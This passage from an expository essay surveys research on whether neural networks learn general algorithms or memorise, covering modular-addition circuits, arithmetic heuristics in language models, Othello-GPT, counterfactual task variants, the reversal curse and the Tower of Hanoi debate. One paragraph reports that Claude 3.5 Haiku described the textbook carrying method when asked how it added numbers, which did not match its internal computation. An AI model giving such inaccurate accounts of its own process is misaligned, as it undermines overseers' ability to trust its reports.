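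This argument doesn't show how the model does it. A program could find the most similar passage in its training text and adapt it. That would be cruder than what critics usually have in mind, but it would still do more than look up answers in a table. The argument also doesn't apply to tasks with few possible questions, where a network could store every answer. The best-understood example of a learned algorithm comes from such a task.

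### From a table to rotations

Modular addition is addition on a circle. On a clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because we add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so the network could infer the order of the numbers only from the sums.

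The network soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the others, as a stored table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It represents a number n by the angle 2πkn/p, where p is the modulus, here 113, and k is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p go round the circle. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of this angle. Later parts of the network combine the angles for the two numbers, a and b, using formulas from school trigonometry:

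cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the network never needs a separate step to find the remainder. It then gives each possible answer c a score by adding up, for several values of k,

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only if the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, a + b − c must be a multiple of p. Only one possible answer c satisfies this, the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

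We can check this with p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which is 9 and leaves 2:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any single value of k would be enough in theory, but the margin can be tiny. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

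The strongest evidence for this account comes from removing parts of the network's output. Removing the part for any one of the five values of k made the network perform much worse. Keeping only those five parts reduced its error by 70%. If the account had missed something the network relied on, this simplified version should have done worse than the original.

The researchers also tracked the change during training. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The rotation method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while scores on new sums hardly changed. The network lost its memorised answers and did well on new sums only after that. The cause was probably weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than a memorised table does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised. With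 enough training data, they generalised without the delay. The test score jumped, but the change inside the network was gradual. The change was also gradual in Li and Webb's networks, though their late shift to a general variable didn't show in their test scores at all.

Beckmann and Queloz count this circuit as an example of principled understanding, the highest of their three tiers. The circuit does more than reproduce its training examples, but its range is small. It can't add with a different modulus, and its number tokens stop at 112, so it can't give the ordinary sum of 55 and 71, which is 126.

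Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for modular addition. Researchers can also overlook an algorithm by describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with a different mathematical tool and found that they turned multiplication into addition. This is possible because, when p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is the remainder when some power of one suitable number is divided by p. With p = 7, we can use powers of 3, since 3² leaves a remainder of 2, 3³ leaves 6 and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12.

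### How language models do arithmetic

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and its method may be less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models had to complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing intermediate steps.

A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator together at the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then raise the score of the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do this. Each neuron tends to respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. If the answer is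 158, no single neuron picks it out, but many of them raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and say that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

They tested the account by switching off all the neurons that implement one heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. They also looked at why the models sometimes fail. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total than when it got a problem right. They had thought that too few heuristics might apply to the difficult problems, but the problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right.

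Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which isn't what they had found inside the model.

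The "6 plus 9" feature in the path for last digits is also active in a list of academic references, where the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. We wouldn't expect a model that had only memorised the date of this reference to make that particular mistake. So the model can use the memorised sum 6 + 9 in a problem that doesn't look like arithmetic.

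### One adder for numbers and months

The difference between an algorithm and a "bag of heuristics" is less clear than the term suggests, because the heuristics may not be unrelated tricks. Like a single heuristic, each value of k in modular addition gives only ambiguous information, and the network picks the right answer because it is the only one that every value of k supports. A neuron that detects even numbers responds to a pattern that repeats every two numbers, and one that detects a particular last digit responds to a pattern that repeats every ten. Such neurons could therefore be part of an orderly method based on circles.

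*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues for this interpretation, using three language models. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line, and build the helix for a sum from those of the two numbers being added. Nikankin and colleagues consider such circular features real but only part of a more complicated mechanism, at least across all four arithmetic operations. The two accounts therefore disagree partly about how much of the calculation the circles explain.

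Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition. It does this even though its vectors for the months lie on a circle, so it could move six places around that circle instead. Queloz and Beckmann report that the calculation takes place in 28 neurons in one layer, using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. A circle that repeats every 5 can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the other circles together can. Goodfire, where some of the researchers work, shows in *a geometric calculator*, a post on the same research, that individual neurons respond in very similar ways across four tasks.

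This is much better evidence of a general procedure than a high score on sums would be, because memorised facts about numbers wouldn't help with months. It also shows that a model's calculations don't necessarily use the structure in its representations. The model represents the months as a circle but doesn't add them by going around it. The same could be true of the maps and colour spaces that researchers have found in language models.

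The procedure also has a limited range. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so these circles alone can't distinguish 14 from 114. The model would need other information for larger sums, and the experiment with months doesn't imply that it can add arbitrarily long numbers.

Models also reuse mechanisms outside arithmetic. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) identified a mechanism in a larger Llama model that tracks how many tokens remain before a target. The model uses it to write a sentence with exactly twelve words, end a DNA sequence at the right place and line up a table made of text characters.

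### Two steps and a shortcut

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku outside arithmetic by asking it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento", as we would expect if it first identifies the state and then the state's capital. Suppressing the features for Dallas made the model name the capitals of other states, whereas suppressing those for "say a capital" made it name things that weren't capitals. The researchers could therefore disturb the two steps separately, which would not be possible if the model had stored only the complete answer.

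But the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both a two-step procedure and a shortcut contributed to the model's answer. Checking only the answer would not reveal this, and an explanation that mentioned only one of the two would be incomplete.

A model may have several circuits for the same ability. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone. They repeated the search twenty times, each time discouraging reuse of the connections they had already found, and discovered several circuits with little overlap. So a model that uses an algorithm for a task may also have a lookup table or a heuristic for it, and the less reliable mechanism may determine the answer in an unfamiliar case.

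### A board inferred from moves

Some abilities seem to require a model of a situation as well as a procedure. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change many discs, but the game records don't state which ones. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or any view of the board.

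It nevertheless learned to propose legal moves almost every time. To test whether it had merely memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, a quarter of all possible games. The model still made illegal moves only about 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. Even the best linear probes, the simplest kind, got a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong. This left room for doubt, because a more powerful probe might be computing the board itself from whatever information the model keeps about past moves.

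Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed much of this doubt in 2023 by training probes to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black discs from white. Linear probes could then read nearly every square correctly. The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but to get from "mine" to "black" a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is by "exclusive or", which a linear probe can't compute. The model had represented the board linearly, from the perspective of the current player.

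Both teams also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in this representation and compared the moves the model then proposed with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The model can't have memorised moves for such boards, so it must compute them from the represented position.

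One objection is that the model could produce an accurate board using rough methods. Nikankin and colleagues cite evidence that Othello-GPT works out its moves with many separate heuristics. They think heuristics may be enough for a board game, which has a limited number of patterns, but not for arithmetic. If Othello-GPT does work this way, it represents the board without having a compact algorithm for the rules of Othello. Nanda and his colleagues also found that the model relied less on its representation of the board near the end of a game. They suggest that simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty.

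Othello is also unusually easy to model because it has 64 squares with three possible states each, no hidden information and no chance events. Beckmann and Queloz warn that tracking such a board doesn't guarantee that a model can track the open-ended world outside the game. They also describe work by Yuan and Søgaard, who found similar board representations in newer and larger models, but those models were learning the same simple game.

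### A city map that doesn't fit together

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each model had to produce the turns between a given starting point and destination. Models trained on shortest routes almost never produced an impossible turn, and nearly all of their complete routes were valid. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from the models' internal activity.

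By the usual standards, these models had learned the map, but Vafa and colleagues also tested pairs of routes against two conditions that a coherent map must meet. First, if two routes end at the same corner and the traveller has the same destination, every onward journey possible after one is possible after the other. Second, if two routes end at different corners, some onward journey should be possible after only one of them. The models trained on shortest routes often failed these tests.

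They also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions. It contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others. The defects mattered when they forced the models to take detours. With detours at a rate of 1%, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

Each wrong turn adds an imaginary street, so a few rare mistakes could distort the map a lot. To test this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes and reconstructed a map from those. It looked far more like Manhattan than the map from the model's routes did.

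Another objection is that the training data was too narrow. A shortest route never goes around a block, so a model trained only on shortest routes gets little information about which inefficient journeys are possible. Vafa and colleagues' own results support this objection. Models trained on random journeys through the same streets did much better on the tests and handled detours better. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random legal games nearly met the conditions for a coherent board, while one trained on championship games did not. Transformers can therefore learn a coherent model of the world from sequences, but good predictions on narrow data don't show that they have.

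### Orbits without a law of force

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues applied the same idea to physics, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around their suns, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between two bodies is

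F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

The researchers trained the model a little further on examples of the forces acting on planets, then tested it on new cases. This task should have been easy if the model already used Newton's law to predict orbits, but its predictions of the forces were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fit those predictions. The formula it found looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

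Accurate predictions of a physical process therefore don't show that a model knows the law behind it. The model may not have needed the law. A single planet moves around its sun in an ellipse, at a speed that follows a simple geometrical rule. Johannes Kepler discovered both facts early in the seventeenth century and used them to predict planetary positions decades before Newton published his law. A network that had learned something like Kepler's rules would also predict those positions well and still fail this test, but we could hardly say that it had only copied its training data.

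The paper compares Kepler with Newton because Newton's law applies to far more than planets, including tides and the paths of cannonballs, which Kepler's ellipses do not explain. A model of the world in this stronger sense should help with new questions about the same world. The experiment tests for that directly, but further training shows what a model can easily learn next. A poor result could therefore also mean that the model contains useful information that a small amount of training failed to reach. One small network trained only on orbits is also weak evidence about a model also trained on physics textbooks.

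### Telling an algorithm from rules of thumb

The studies suggest some tests that distinguish the three things a network might have learned.

| What the network has learned | New cases | Effect of a change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| A table | Right only by luck | Changing an entry affects one stored case |
| Rules of thumb | Right where the rules happen to favour the correct answer | Removing a rule mostly affects the cases it covers |
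| An algorithm | Right throughout its range | Changing an intermediate result changes the answer as the procedure predicts |

We can't use high accuracy to distinguish between the last two rows, because a large enough set of rules may cover every case in the test. We also can't distinguish them by whether many parts contribute to the answer, because many parts contribute in both the heuristics for subtraction and the rotations for modular addition. The rotations are an algorithm because we can prove from a description of the method that the right answer always gets the highest score. Nobody has given such a proof for the heuristics in Llama, and the model gets some sums wrong.

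A proof of this kind concerns an idealised method, which a trained network only approximates. Researchers must therefore also show that the network follows the method closely, as Nanda and colleagues did by removing everything else, and state the range over which it does. Modular addition with p = 113 is a clear case of a learned algorithm by these criteria. The adder that Llama uses for both numbers and months is probably a learned algorithm over a limited range. The taxi models don't meet the criteria, because a few detours revealed that their directions didn't come from one consistent map.

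The clearest results come from small networks with narrow tasks. The network for modular addition has one layer, Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, and the taxi and orbit models were each trained on one kind of data. Researchers could draw detailed conclusions because the training data was easy to control and they knew the right answer to every question. Explanations of larger language models are less complete. The evidence on them comes mainly from short questions and from models released in 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than today's best.

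These experiments also examined what a model can do before it writes its first word. A reasoning model can write out a long addition column by column, so that each step requires adding only a few digits. It could do each step with memorised sums, such as 6 + 9, and still be carrying out a general algorithm. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found would then limit how reliably the model performs each step, but not the length of the numbers it can add.

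## What happens when familiar problems are altered

A model might do long addition using memorised sums, but these are correct only in base 10. In base 9, 6 + 8 is written as 15, meaning one nine and five ones. A model that has learned how carrying works could adapt to this, whereas one that relies on memorised sums would keep answering 14.

Researchers use such changes to test step 4, the claim that a system without understanding can only reproduce patterns from its training data. If that were literally true, models should fail whenever a change makes the familiar answer wrong, whereas the change should make little difference to models with fully general procedures. Most results fall in between and depend heavily on the model.

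### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks. They describe a task as a function

f_w(x) = y

where x is the problem, y is the answer and w is the set of conditions that everyone normally takes for granted. Most tests of generalisation change x. Wu and colleagues changed w and left the general method the same. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in base 10 but 42 in base 9, since 5 + 6 makes one nine and two ones, so we write 2 and carry 1.

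Researchers gave early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. To check that a model understood the instruction, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right in base 9. When told to think step by step, it solved 98.2% of the addition problems in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9, and none of the other models reached 10% in base 9. They then put worked examples in GPT-4's prompt.

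| Base | No examples | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Familiarity therefore mattered more than closeness to base 10. Showing GPT-4 sixteen examples didn't change its weights, and so few examples can't supply the answers to a thousand other sums. GPT-4 must therefore already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9, but it often failed to use it without examples.

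The drop in accuracy varied across other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the program was in a version of the language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. The largest drop, from 98% to 9%, came when GPT-4 had to work out the coordinates of objects from compass directions that had been rotated by 180 degrees. In chess, it could tell whether an opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but this fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. GPT-4 had correctly stated where the pieces now stood.

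Wu and colleagues accept that some altered tasks may simply be harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. They suspect that people could adapt given enough time, but did not test any human participants. Models that did well on the normal version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one, so the researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

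Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way, using problems whose rules contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. Their written reasoning suggested that they had relied on what they remembered.

Larger recent models can do much better. In the 2026 study of environmental calculations described earlier, the strongest configuration failed only 3% of the altered problems whose original versions it could solve. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports much lower scores, with 64.62 for GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, and 59.11 for Claude Opus 4.7. But its open-ended questions require a model to trace the long-term consequences of an imaginary change, and the score depends on how coherent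 and complete its causal reasoning is. An answer can therefore lose points for leaving something out even if the model never falls back on the familiar case. The scores show that the task is hard for current models, but they don't measure how often the models recite.

### Probable and improbable answers

A change can also keep the rule the same and make only the answer unusual. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that this would affect models' performance. They reasoned that a model trained mostly to predict internet text should be biased towards probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

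One of their tasks used shift ciphers, in which each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places earlier in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, although both are equally easy to decode by rule. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher. It wrongly decoded the same message from the rare cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence whose first word has the right first letter and length.

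Probability theory suggests why this happens. A system that must guess a message from a cipher text should weigh how well each message fits the text against how common the message is:

P(message | text) ∝ P(text | message) × P(message)

A system that applied the rule perfectly would give every wrong message a zero for fit, so it wouldn't matter how common each message was. But suppose a less reliable system scores the right message only ten times higher for fit than a wrong one. If the wrong message is a hundred times more common than the right one, the system will favour the wrong message by ten to one.

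The table compares some of GPT-4's results with those of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview a year later in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

| Task | Model | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | GPT-4 | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | GPT-4 | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
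| Decode a shift cipher | GPT-4 | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| Decode a shift cipher | o1-preview | Probable answer: 92% | Improbable answer: 47% |

On ciphers, o1-preview did almost as well with improbable messages as GPT-4 had done with probable ones, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the message was. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms correctly every time from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time from the second letters, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The difference in accuracy between common and rare versions reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made a task harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

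These results count against the claim that a model can only copy, because o1-preview decoded nearly half of the improbable messages, which it is very unlikely to have seen before. But it got more than half of them wrong, which counts against calling it a reliable decoder. Sensitivity to probability doesn't prove that a system has no rule, since people who solve cryptograms also guess likely words. However, a person who knows the shift can check every letter, while o1-preview often got the message wrong even though it could write out intermediate steps.

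### School mathematics with changed details

GSM8K is a collection of over 8,000 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren that developers used for several years to show how well their models reasoned. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

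Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which may be because some of the originals were in their training data. Changing names lowered scores less than changing numbers did. GPT-4o's average drop was negligible, so having seen the original questions can't explain much of its score.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much scores varied between versions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets of 100 questions were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart. They argue that we wouldn't expect this from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But a pupil who makes careless mistakes would vary too. If someone has an 80% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of the score on 100 questions is

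√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, which is 18 points. The spread would be somewhat smaller if some questions were always easy. The variation in the study is therefore no larger than chance could produce. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised a similar statistical objection in 2025. The lower averages are better evidence of a weakness than the spread.

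The researchers also made the problems longer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer becomes $24, and if bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it becomes $18. Every model did worse as clauses were added, and each addition reduced accuracy by more than the last. A fixed chance of error at each step would make each drop smaller than the last, so something else must have contributed. One possibility is that a clause can add more than one step, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

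Their most striking test added a clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's performance on such problems fell by over 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the clause didn't help most of the stronger ones, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

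Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. That fits the kiwi problem quite well, because school problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need. But if a model follows the rule "use every number", it has learned a rule of thumb that works for most school problems and isn't retrieving a stored answer. It had probably never seen the numbers in the kiwi problem together.

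Models can also ignore a detail that does matter. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Tomer Ullman altered a well-known test of false belief in 2023. In the original, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should expect it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed altered versions like this one. As with the kiwis, the model treated a new problem as the usual one.

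Later work by Pi and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann also describe, suggests a different reason for many of these errors. The models hadn't inferred that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. Many errors disappeared when the prompt said so. If one more sentence is enough to correct an error, the model lacked information that text can supply, even if a critic could say that we should expect such errors from a system that has never seen a bag.

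### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a language model can learn that A is B without being able to say that B is A. They invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", so that no model could already know them. They wrote 30 versions of each fact and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (trained the finished model a little further). In one group of facts the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after.

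| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The largest GPT-3 model gave almost no correct answers when asked about the facts in reverse order, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger data sets, trying other models and adding facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

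A similar imbalance appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities. Given the names of those parents, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

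The way a model learns to predict text may explain this. If the text says "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", training makes the description more probable after the name. The model never has to produce the name after the description, so the weights needed for that may hardly change. People have a mild form of the same problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

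The failure does not extend to facts in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when its prompt states "A is B". Ishita, who uses the reversal curse as evidence that models lack grounding, writes that the failure seems to persist for fictional facts first introduced during testing, but cites no experiment for this. Berglund and colleagues' results support her if she means facts that a model learns through fine-tuning, but contradict her if she means facts in the prompt.

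The difference matters because a model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can apply the symmetry of "is", but it can't retrieve a fact from its weights in the reverse of the order it learned. Ishita also objects that newer models may succeed with celebrities only because their training data now contains those facts in both orders. That may be true, but it would explain the models' success with those particular facts without showing that they lack the rule.

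Changes in training can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns partly by filling in gaps and so can use the words on both sides. On a reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, and those models did far better on reversals.

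These results count strongly against Ishita's explanation. Reversed text gives a model no more contact with the world than the original did, and no reason to care whether it makes mistakes. If a lack of grounding caused the reversal curse, reordering the words should not help.

### Inferring what the training data leaves out

In other experiments, models drew conclusions that their training data never stated. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and an unknown place called City 50337. No training example said which city it was. Afterwards the models could often identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it, without the distances in the prompt and without writing intermediate steps.

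To identify Paris, a model must combine many separate training examples, because a single distance leaves a whole circle of possible places. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for more complicated patterns. But a system limited to reproducing its training text could have given only distances.

The direction of the question may explain why a model can work out the identity of a city from scattered distances but not who directed a film, even when the director is stated directly in the training data. The city questions start from the new name, "City 50337", and training has changed what the model associates with that name. The film questions start from the description and ask for the new name. On this account, fine-tuning can teach a model a lot about what follows from A, such as a name, without teaching it to get to A from B, such as a description.

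### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose rules stay the same while the size grows, including the Tower of Hanoi from the Tufts experiment, here with discs on three pegs. Moving n discs requires moving the top n − 1 out of the way, then the largest disc, then the other n − 1 again. The shortest solution therefore has

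2ⁿ − 1

moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the length. The researchers asked for the complete list of moves and accepted only lists without mistakes.

Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. OpenAI's o3-mini was no better. Marcus considers this devastating because programs have solved the puzzle since 1957 and the web is full of code for it. Mirzadeh told him that the models did no better when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the method, not only finding it.

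Requiring a long list of moves is a strict test, because one mistake makes the whole solution wrong. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
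| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0% | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve ten discs only about 36% of the time and fifteen discs almost never. A model can therefore fail the largest puzzles even when it applies the right method almost perfectly.

But this can't be the whole explanation of what happened to Claude. If it solved seven discs 80% of the time and was equally reliable on every move, it got each move right about 99.82% of the time. At that rate it would solve eight discs about 64% of the time, but it hardly ever did. Either it made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle or it did something different. The Apple researchers found that models wrote less reasoning once a puzzle became hard enough, even though they had room for more.

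Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author and later called the paper a joke that contained errors. Two of its objections are still worth considering. One is that models can write only a limited amount of text, and some had written that they would cut the list short. At roughly ten tokens a move, fifteen discs would take over 300,000 tokens, but the Apple researchers allowed only 64,000. The objection is therefore decisive for fifteen discs, but it doesn't explain failure with eight, which need only about 2,500 tokens for the final list.

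Lawsen's other objection concerns a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The Apple study still counted the models' answers as failures, so those results should be discarded. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that needs 31. The number of moves can't explain that difference. The river-crossing puzzle is probably rarer in training data, which would fit the pattern McCoy and colleagues found.

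Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, and they wrote correct ones. This shows that they could state the general method, but it is poor evidence that they could work it out themselves, because such programs are common on the web. Apple's test and Lawsen's measure different abilities, since a model can recall a method without being able to follow it for hundreds of steps.

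Marcus acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He replies that people fail because they lack memory, which computers have plenty of, and that we build machines to be more reliable than we are. That is a good reason not to trust a model with such tasks, but it doesn't show that the model has no general method, since we don't conclude that about people who lose count.

A later experiment supports the view that many failures come from accumulated errors. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the method and the current position, and an ordinary program collected several answers and chose the move by vote. The program contributed to the success by keeping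 track of the position and filtering out errors, but the result still shows that the model could apply the rule in positions far beyond any list of moves it could have produced alone.

### Written reasoning in small networks

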